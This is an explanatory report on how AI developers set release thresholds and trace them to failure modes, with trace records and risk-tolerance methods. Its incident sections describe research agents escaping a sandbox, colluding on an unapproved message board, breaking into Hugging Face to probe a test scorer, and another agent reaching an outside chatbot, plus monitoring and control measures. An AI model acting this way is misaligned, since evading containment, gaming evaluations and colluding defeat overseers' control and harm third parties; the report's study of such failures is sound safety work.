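# Go/no-go thresholds for releasing AI models, and how to trace each one to the failure it guards against

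## What a release gate decides and what its threshold stands for

Companies that develop large AI models test each new model before releasing it to the public. Testers look at whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, whether its protections hold against users who try to get round them, and how often it does things nobody asked for. Before the model can be released, reviewers must compare the results with conditions the company wrote down in advance. This checkpoint is called a release gate.

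Most of these conditions come from documents called frontier safety frameworks or policies, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that tests such models for dangerous abilities.

A review can end with a release, a hold, or a release with conditions. OpenAI chose a release with conditions for its Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That met the highest cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reported that OpenAI planned to offer Astra to a limited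 group first, had made it harder to use for harmful cyber requests, and would watch its activity for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. In November, OpenAI named GPT-6.1 Astra as one of the models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A hold can also come before a model is trained. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and had moved the start of training from November to January to meet them.

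The go/no-go threshold is the value of a measurement at which the decision at the gate changes. Reviewers make a false go when they release a model whose risk exceeds what the company has accepted, and a false no-go when they hold back a model whose risk is within that limit. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely, and only better evidence reduces both.

### Cooking poultry as an example

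The US Department of Agriculture tells cooks to heat poultry to 165 °F, about 74 °C, at its thickest part. The harm this rule guards against is food poisoning. A failure mode is one specific way the harm can come about. Here, live *Salmonella* bacteria survive in undercooked meat and infect whoever eats it. (For an AI model, the failure may lie with the model, its users or its safeguards.) Cooks can't count bacteria at the stove, so they measure temperature as a proxy. The threshold is 74 °C, and below it the cook must keep cooking.

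A cooking temperature of 74 °C is a good threshold because microbiologists understand how heat kills *Salmonella*. The bacterium also dies at somewhat lower temperatures if they last for minutes, but at 74 °C it dies within seconds, so the cook doesn't have to time anything. Someone could write the whole chain of failure mode, harm, proxy, threshold and action on a card. For an AI model, such a card is a trace record, and its main use is to let other people look for what the threshold leaves out.

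A chicken can pass a thermometer check at 74 °C and still make people ill. A thermometer too near the surface measures the wrong part. A knife used on the raw bird and then on the salad spreads bacteria to food that won't be cooked. The bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* can leave food with a toxin that cooking doesn't destroy. Placing the thermometer properly solves the first problem, but no temperature threshold prevents the other two, so they need separate rules.

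For AI models, more steps connect a threshold to the harm it guards against, and those steps are less certain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that pairs each threshold with the harm it stands for. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the lower of two thresholds, "High", when it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats. The corresponding harm is more frequent terrorism with such weapons by non-state groups. At this threshold, OpenAI requires strong security during development and strong safeguards against misuse before release outside the company. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

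That row is based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps, and what now prevents it. Here, anyone with a basic technical background could cause the harm, and lack of skill is the main thing stopping them now. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the best alternative. OpenAI fixes the alternative at the tools available in 2021, so its baseline does not rise as new models become widely available.

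The row has no number in it, though, so someone still has to pick a test and decide which score counts as "meaningful" help. Thresholds are usually written this way. METR found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other companies, and Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is new. So a framework typically describes a capability threshold in words (a level of ability at which a model could contribute to a named harm unless the developer adds safeguards) and pairs it with a cut-off score on a test, often in a separate document. A model may score below the cut-off and still have the ability that the words describe.

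### Five kinds of threshold

Reviewers take their measurements at very different distances from the harm. There are five kinds in use:

- Training compute: the amount of calculation that went into training the model, which lies furthest from the harm because it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.
- Capability: what the model can do, or help a person do, which is nearer but still leaves out whether anyone will use the ability and what would stop them.
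- Estimated risk: the likelihood and size of the harm itself, which leaves no distance on paper and a great deal of uncertainty in the estimate.
- Safeguard performance: how reliably a protection blocks, detects or stops what it is there to stop, which lies close to the harm on the routes that testers tried and tells them little about other routes.
- Rate of unwanted behaviour: how often the model does something its developers do not want in a set of test situations, which is as close to the harm as those situations are to real use.

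The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, sets out the trade-offs among compute, capability and risk thresholds. The Forum regards compute as an initial filter at best. It sees risk thresholds as the most directly linked to what society cares about, and cites aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But AI developers lack aviation's decades of data and well-understood failure modes. Setting a risk threshold also requires someone to state a risk tolerance, which is the likelihood and severity of a given harm that the decision-maker will accept.

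Companies have begun to estimate risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It describes its approach to harmful manipulation as still at an early stage.

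Most companies have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise; METR found them in nine of the twelve policies. They are easier to measure than risk and more clearly connected to harm than compute is. Meta ties its thresholds more closely to harm. Its staff start by naming a catastrophic outcome, then describe scenarios that could produce it and ask whether the model would uniquely enable one of them. The Forum treats this as a separate type, "outcome-based". This report counts it as a capability threshold that specifies the route to harm, because testers still measure what the model adds to somebody's ability.

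Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, a safeguard threshold sets how well the protections it needs must perform before it can be released. Limits on unwanted behaviour concern what a model tends to do, regardless of what it can do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, allows for such limits. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add "propensities" and risk estimates. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached.

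### How review works at the end of 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the most detailed recent public account of a company's gates. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI tightened its requirements after its models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

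During research, the model trains and works in a sandbox, a closed environment with no live internet access. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring here because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's post, gives a fuller description. OpenAI can halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds, but that time is counted only from the order to stop. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. The work stopped after a further two and a half hours, and most of the delay came before the order to stop.

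At the next stage, OpenAI's employees use the model for ordinary work. This gives it access to the internet and to the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. The model must first undergo tests of its alignment and of how easily monitors can spot its misbehaviour. Some tests check for specific failures, such as bypassing a security restriction, while others replay records of real coding work to see how the model tends to act. OpenAI also sets up classifiers, programs that screen requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, in the same configuration it will use for the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that once the model is in use, monitoring focuses mainly on data leaving the company or going to unauthorised recipients.

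External release exposes a model to people who will try to make it do harm. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety evaluations, attacks its own safeguards with automated tools, and publishes the results in a "system card". Outside parties test the most capable models. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use, so they have a record of what the model did in real work, which laboratory tests cannot provide.

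Different gates guard against different failures and call for different evidence. A low rate of compliance with malicious requests supports external release, but it is nearly irrelevant to whether the model might copy confidential files while helping an engineer. Which gate a threshold governs also depends on how strict the threshold is. Under the OpenAI framework, a "High" finding generally requires safeguards before external deployment, and for cybersecurity before large-scale internal use as well. A "Critical" finding requires safeguards during development.

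At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes expert recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group reviews a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on how well the protections work, then judges the remaining risk. In the November post, OpenAI is less definite, writing only that the advisory group "may" review its determinations. Reviewers use test scores to help judge whether the protections together are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", but the scores alone don't settle the question.

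Gates are also moving earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from trial and feedback. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI called that an aspiration for now.

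ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to OpenAI's internal models and systems, with public reports to follow. This access lets them find faults that the company missed, but the framework still leaves approval to OpenAI's leadership. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to change that across the industry. Mathur reports that his proposal would let regulators block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

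### The frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company is now rewriting, is essentially a table of capability thresholds with an action attached to each. Anthropic's early versions were similar. They defined capability levels and the protections each one required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, instead centres on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with provision for external review. The old safety levels are now in an appendix.

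Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still includes capability thresholds, with updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. It also covers a review before internal deployment. For misaligned models, however, the report uses a series of claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is low, to reach an overall assessment of risk. This makes Anthropic's approach closer to an estimate of risk than OpenAI's table is, but its threshold is harder for an outsider to check.

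Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the version in METR's December 2025 comparison, uses "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. Its method for setting them comes closest to a trace record. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow each one. A model that lacks those capabilities can't follow that path, but the method doesn't account for paths the company failed to foresee.

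All three companies depend on someone having listed the right paths to harm. Anthropic makes this explicit in its Risk Report, where one of the numbered claims is that its threat modelling is sufficient. A reader can check any threshold by asking whether a model could pass it and still cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

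## Naming the failure mode before choosing a number

Someone has to write down what the harm is and how it would happen before anyone can ask whether a model could pass a threshold and still cause it. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company starts its evaluations from measurement goals, "often guided by a threat model", so presumably some of those goals are set without one.

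"Cyber risk" is a common heading in safety frameworks, but it is too broad to test. It covers both a criminal asking a model to write ransomware and a model breaking into someone's computers unprompted while working on another task. Reviewers who test whether the model refuses criminal requests learn something about the first risk but almost nothing about the second.

A usable statement is longer. For example: a criminal group with a few programmers, none of whom can find new flaws in software, uses ordinary paid accounts to have the public model find one in a records system that many hospitals run. With the model's help the group builds an attack, locks the records at dozens of hospitals and demands payment. Doctors delay treatment and some patients die. What stops the group today is its lack of specialist skill. This version has six parts, and each settles something about the test:

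- Actor: whose skills and budget the testers should assume.
- Action: what the model has to do, or help with, for the test to count it.
- Conditions: which version of the model to test, with which tools and safeguards switched on.
- Steps to harm: the places along the route where a measurement is possible.
- Severity: how costly a false go would be.
- What now stops it: the obstacle a model would have to remove for the harm to become more likely. If the group could already do the work without the model, the model adds little risk.

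One way to check the wording of a failure statement is to give it to two test teams that don't talk to each other. If they build tests of different things, the statement is too vague. It should also be precise enough that, after an incident, people can agree on whether the incident was the failure it describes.

### Methods from older industries

Engineers have long worked this way. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts list the ways each component of a system can fail, along with each failure's cause, its effect on the rest of the system and how anyone would notice it. Many later versions also multiply three scores into a "risk priority number" for ranking the entries. When reviewers apply the method to an AI model, the components include the classifier that screens requests, the sandbox, the monitor and the person who answers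 its alerts. A classifier can miss a harmful request, or it can go down without anyone noticing, and those failures need different tests. The method is weaker at identifying harm that comes from several failures together, or from parts that all work as designed.

Food safety inspectors use a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Pillsbury, a food company, developed it with NASA and the US Army in the 1960s for astronauts' meals, because testing enough of the finished food to be sure it was safe would have used up most of the batch. The producer lists the hazards, finds the steps where it can control each one, and sets a critical limit at each of those steps. It also chooses how to monitor the limit and decides in advance what to do if the limit isn't met. For poultry, the control point is cooking and the critical limit is 74 °C.

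HACCP also requires validation, meaning evidence that keeping to the limit controls the hazard. This is separate from monitoring, which checks that the cook kept to the limit. A company would be monitoring a limit it hadn't validated if it checked that every model scored below its cut-off on a biology test but had never shown that models below the cut-off are of little use to a would-be attacker.

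AI developers could borrow the practice of traceability from carmakers. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers start from a hazard in a particular driving situation, such as the brakes coming on by themselves at motorway speed. They rate the hazard, write a safety goal, derive requirements from the goal and link each requirement to a test. They can then follow the links in either direction to find hazards that have no test and tests that serve no hazard. An AI developer that traced its benchmarks back to hazards in this way would probably find some that it runs mainly because they are available.

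Such links also supply the evidence for a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a particular deployment context. This matters because evidence about a model in one setting may be of little use in judging the same model in another.

### The trace record

A trace record puts all of this on one page. The table is a completed example for an invented failure in which a coding agent (a model that writes and runs commands on a user's computer) changes or deletes data outside the folder its user authorised.

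| Field | What it should state | Coding agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Actor and action | While working for an honest user, the agent changes or deletes a file outside the authorised folder |
| Conditions | Version, tools, permissions, active safeguards | Release version with a command line and the user's own permissions; the user does not read every command |
| Steps to harm | The route, in order | The task hits an obstacle, such as a full disk; the agent chooses a command that reaches outside the folder; the computer runs it; the user notices too late to undo it |
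| Harm and severity | Who loses what, and whether they can get it back | The user or colleagues lose work: a nuisance if they have a backup, permanent if they do not |
| Present barriers | What stops it now | File permissions, a prompt before risky commands, backups; some users turn the prompt off |
| Proxy measure | What testers count | Attempts to change or delete files outside the folder, on disposable copies of a computer |
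| Validation | Evidence that the proxy tracks the harm | Comparison of test results with incidents logged during internal use |
| Threshold | The value at which the decision changes | Not yet set |
| Gate and action | Where the threshold applies and what follows | Before internal use and again before release; hold the model, or block it from writing outside the folder |
| Known gaps | Related harms the measure misses | Damage inside the folder; leaks of files the agent only reads |
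| Owner and triggers | Who maintains the record and what reopens it | A named engineer; any incident, new tool or change in permissions |

The testers count attempts, including those a barrier stops. If they counted only lost files, an agent could look safe because the test computer was well configured, but still delete the files of a user who had turned the prompt off.

"Authorised" also needs a definition. Suppose the user's folder contains a shortcut to a drive that the whole team shares, and the agent tidies up the drive. One grader might count this as inside the folder and another as outside, so the measured rate would depend on who was grading. The record's author has to choose a rule, and here the rule is that the data's actual location counts, so the shared drive is outside. If the user explicitly asks the agent to delete a file somewhere else, that request extends the authorisation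 to that file only.

The threshold stays blank for now because its value depends on how much of this harm the company will accept and how often users will give the agent such tasks.

### Which step to measure

A route to harm usually has several steps that testers could measure. The most informative step to test is one that the route requires, that the actor can't manage today, and that the model might help with. If the model doesn't help at that step, the actor still can't complete the route. A test of that step can serve as a rule-out test, meaning that a low score shows the model lacks an ability but a high score doesn't prove the model has it. OpenAI relies on this asymmetry in its Frontier Governance Framework.

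That framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and for loss of control. The second CBRN tier, like the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, concerns help to novices. General facts make a poor test of such help, since a search engine already supplies them. A novice is more likely to get stuck when laboratory work goes wrong and there is no expert to ask, and OpenAI gives successful troubleshooting as an example of the second tier. But its examples for the first tier also include troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, so a general troubleshooting quiz wouldn't separate the two. Testers would need problems that a novice couldn't solve even with the manuals.

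The table compares the upper tiers with the parts of a failure mode.

| Tier | What a model must do to reach it | Who acts | What the wording omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber 2 | Remove bottlenecks to larger attack campaigns, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Small organisations | The victim and the loss |
| Cyber 3 | Find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits without human intervention, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Unspecified | Who sets the goal, the victim and the loss |
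| CBRN 2 | Give meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, towards creating known biological or chemical threats | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The steps from the help to an attack |
| CBRN 3 | Enable the development of a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a biological one without human intervention | An expert; unspecified for the second route | The steps from the threat to an attack |
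| Loss of control 2 | Roughly match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection | The model | What it would do undetected, and to whom |
| Loss of control 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects, with enough stealth that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control | The model | What it would do undetected, and to whom |

CBRN 2 comes closest to naming a failure because it specifies an actor, an action and a baseline, and the obstacle is easy to infer. Cyber 2 also identifies who benefits and what holds them back. Cyber 3 describes an ability, and the loss-of-control tiers mostly do too, although "evade detection" points to a particular safeguard that would fail. OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement.

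The lowest tiers are mostly general descriptions. Cyber 1 covers a model whose help is no better than public resources "and/or" one that gives material technical assistance to an attack already under way, and a reviewer would surely want to tell those apart. Harmful manipulation has no tiers, even though OpenAI names failures such as election interference in defining the category. The company thinks monitoring after release is better suited to many of these harms than testing before it. That may be right, but it means no manipulation result would change the release decision.

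Cyber 3's broad wording doesn't specify who acts, so it also covers a model that attacks a system nobody asked it to attack. A tier written only around criminals would miss that case. But broad wording gives testers less guidance on what to build, so a broad tier needs several trace records beneath it.

It can also be hard to trace a tier to the severity of harm it guards against. In this framework OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, far below the bar for "severe harm" in its Preparedness Framework. Yet the test for novices is almost the same in both, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone which level of harm the test was meant to prevent.

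### The Hugging Face incident and the place of the gate

Even a well-worded release threshold would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The harm happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release decision to which a threshold could apply.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran tests like this, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need on release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) described as newly released, also took part.

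OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

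According to the first accounts, the purpose of the attack was to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board, but they mistakenly assumed that the scorer also checked how they had got them. If the failure mode is written as "agent steals answers", the obvious remedy is to hide the answers better, which would have done little about agents that already had them.

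METR's evidence has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts. They analysed these largely with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

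The figures in that account most relevant to setting a threshold come from tests OpenAI ran after the incident. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The conditions field exists because a reviewer who tested only the public configuration could have seen a reassuringly low rate and learned little about the setting in which the harm occurred.

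OpenAI had earlier opportunities to measure this behaviour. Its staff reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe beyond the test environment had risen during the run. Training had then reinforced the behaviour. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July didn't know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. A sighting like the one in May should reopen a trace record, so the record needs an owner whom colleagues know to tell.

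OpenAI had one rule that applied during development, the Preparedness Framework's requirement for models at the "Critical" level. Some safety experts told Fortune that the models in the attack may have crossed into a category that should have triggered a pause. But the rule takes effect only if someone finds out that a model is Critical, and the tests that would show this are dangerous to run on such a model, so testing needs its own gate.

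OpenAI has since moved some of its controls earlier. Before July, it concentrated monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and the monitors did not cover the ExploitGym tests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitors now cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

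The training guidelines that OpenAI published in September would give each of several senior managers a veto over a training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They also propose blocking thresholds for models that recognise when they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so internal and external deployment still need gates from another source.

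### Looking for failures that are not on the list

Analysts usually look for failure modes in two ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes working back from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, to what a model might contribute, and working forward from what models can do to possible harm. It recommends combining the two. Developers also consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study how people use models after release.

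A developer can list a failure without setting a threshold for it. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A severe risk that nobody can yet measure doesn't meet these criteria. OpenAI put several such areas, including "Undermining Safeguards", into "research categories". So fifteen months before its agents got round their isolation controls, the company had named something close to that failure but had set no threshold for it.

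Incidents can reveal failure modes that analysts missed or described vaguely. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. They should also ask whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. Outside assessors may help before anything goes wrong. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the brief for Apollo Research, which will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not give them incentives to subvert their developers' intentions. Checking a fixed set of claims is easier to finish than an open search, but it could leave other failures unexamined.

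Reviewers can roughly estimate how many failure modes they have missed by having two teams draw up separate lists. Suppose one team finds 20 failure modes and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's entries. If it also found half of all the failure modes, the total is about 30. Together the teams have listed 25, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. People with similar training tend to think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate of missing failures too low.

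No method can show that a list of failure modes is complete. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, and the people who misuse it change their methods in response to safeguards. Failures also combine. An analyst who studied one isolated agent at a time could easily have missed what 1,200 of them would do with a shared message board, an incident that one of METR's investigators described on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

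Some protections work without a complete list of failure modes. OpenAI's monitors look for broad signs of trouble, such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever task the agent is doing. They could catch a new route to a break-in, but they would probably not have caught the flattery of users in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days in 2025.

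## Deciding how much harm is acceptable

The coding agent's trace record still has no threshold, because nobody has said how much lost work is too much. Any release means accepting some risk. Suppose the developer picks a round number and agrees to release the agent if it reaches outside the authorised folder in no more than one task in 10,000. If users give it ten million such tasks a year, the developer has set a risk tolerance of up to about 1,000 attempts a year, even if nobody wrote that figure down or would have agreed to it if asked.

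Regulators often leave AI companies to decide how much risk to tolerate, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). OpenAI's choice is hard to see from outside. Its Frontier Governance Framework rules out deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and its Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI puts no number on either phrase.

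### Ways of stating a tolerance

The simplest way to state how much harm is acceptable is to set a maximum yearly probability for harm of a given severity. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated probability is above one in 5,000 a year.

That figure doesn't cover accidents that kill five people or 5,000. A frequency-number curve covers the whole range by setting a maximum frequency for accidents with at least a given number of deaths. The Dutch guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances allowed accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, 100 or more once in ten million years, and 1,000 or more once in a billion years. Each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold, so the guideline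 is much stricter about one large accident than about many small ones with the same total deaths.

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a set period, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. A company that worries mainly about catastrophes would do better with a curve that plots probability against harm.

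Some companies describe an unacceptable outcome instead. Meta says it will stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of its threat scenarios and it can't mitigate the risk, according to the passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026, saying it would be better to give up building superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses people, than to risk losing control of humanity's future, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Taken literally, OpenAI's position tolerates no risk at all, but no test can show that a risk is zero, so reviewers would still need to know what probability of losing control counts as "risking" it.

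A tolerance also needs a unit, such as risk per release or risk per year. A company that accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per release, and releases ten models a year, has accepted a chance of roughly one in 100 per year. *CENTRY* addresses a related problem with a "risk budget", which limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute.

### Aviation's one in a billion

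Aviation regulators have published both a numerical risk limit and the reasoning behind it. For large passenger aircraft, US and European guidance limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board.

The regulators started from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes. About a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse than that. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each one to occur about once per billion flight hours.

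The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. But because it is written down, an engineer who thinks an aircraft has 200 such conditions can calculate that the limit should be one in two billion. AI developers lack aviation's data, but they could still copy its method of stating a total, dividing it among the failure modes and publishing the assumptions.

### Using a tolerance to set capability thresholds

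*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk estimates mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first define risk thresholds, such as a maximum increase, in percentage points, in the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage. Staff would then work out what a model would need to be able to do to cause an increase that large, and set the capability threshold accordingly. Reviewers deciding whether to release a model would rely mainly on the capability threshold. They could also consider a direct estimate of the risk, but cautiously, giving it more weight if such estimates become more reliable.

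The main reason for starting with risk is that a capability threshold can't be judged on its own. A reader can't tell whether "meaningful help to novices" is the right place to draw the line without knowing how much additional terrorism the company thinks would result and how much it would accept. With a common measure of harm, readers can also see whether a company is far stricter about biology than about cyberattacks. Risk estimates are still a poor basis for the release decision itself, because nobody can yet make them reliably, while testers can at least measure capabilities.

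Critics of putting numbers on these risks point out that there is very little data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) partly addresses this by splitting a scenario into steps and first estimating what each step would look like without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice. Analysts then estimate how much a model changes each step. This should work best for cybercrime, which leaves plenty of records. Biological terrorism has been rare, so its estimates depend more on judgement, and loss of control has no record to use as a baseline.

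Numbers can also look more exact than they are. An estimate of "one in 1,000 a year" may be the middle of a range from one in 100 to one in 10,000. If the tolerance is also one in 1,000, the estimate just passes, but the evidence hasn't shown that the risk is acceptable. Reporting the range makes this clear, and a cautious reviewer would compare its upper end, one in 100, with the tolerance. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to capabilities, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

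The most serious objection to using risk estimates in release decisions is that the company making them wants to release the model. If an estimate multiplies the probabilities of five steps, an analyst who halves each one cuts the total 32-fold, and no single change has to look unreasonable. A verdict of "sufficiently minimized" is open to the same bias, and an estimate gives outsiders more to check, but only if they can see the five numbers. Some details of biological threats are too dangerous to publish. Koessler and colleagues' indirect route helps limit the bias because staff can set the capability threshold before they know how the next model will score. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears much of it.

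### What counts as severe harm

In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it set the Preparedness Framework's threshold high so that the most severe risks would get the attention they deserve.

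Many serious incidents fall between the two thresholds. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the 2025 cyberattack that halted production at Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy about £1.9 billion. That is more than $1 billion but only roughly a hundredth of the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

Neither definition is a risk tolerance, because neither gives a probability. Each one fixes which harms the thresholds have to prevent, so changing it should set off a review of every threshold below it. If OpenAI lowered the Preparedness Framework's bar to 50 deaths, for example:

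- The list of failure modes would probably grow. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of that framework because it doesn't fit the current definition of severe harm, and would have to look at it again.
- Some capability thresholds would need to come down, since a model may need less ability to help kill 50 people than to help kill thousands.
- Monitoring might need to work faster. One of the framework's arguments for safety is that monitors can catch malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and a user could reach 50 deaths sooner.
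- The accepted probability would need restating, because a company might reasonably tolerate a smaller accident more often than a larger one.

A review could leave a threshold unchanged. Help with making a biological weapon might lead to 50 deaths or 5,000 depending on what the attacker did next, so the same capability threshold could serve both definitions of severe harm. This is one possible explanation for the near-identical wording in OpenAI's two frameworks. It is less convincing for cyberattacks, because criminals have already caused billion-dollar losses without the automation that the "High" threshold describes. If the rewrite reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) changes the definition of severe harm but not the thresholds, OpenAI should explain why the thresholds still fit.

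### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

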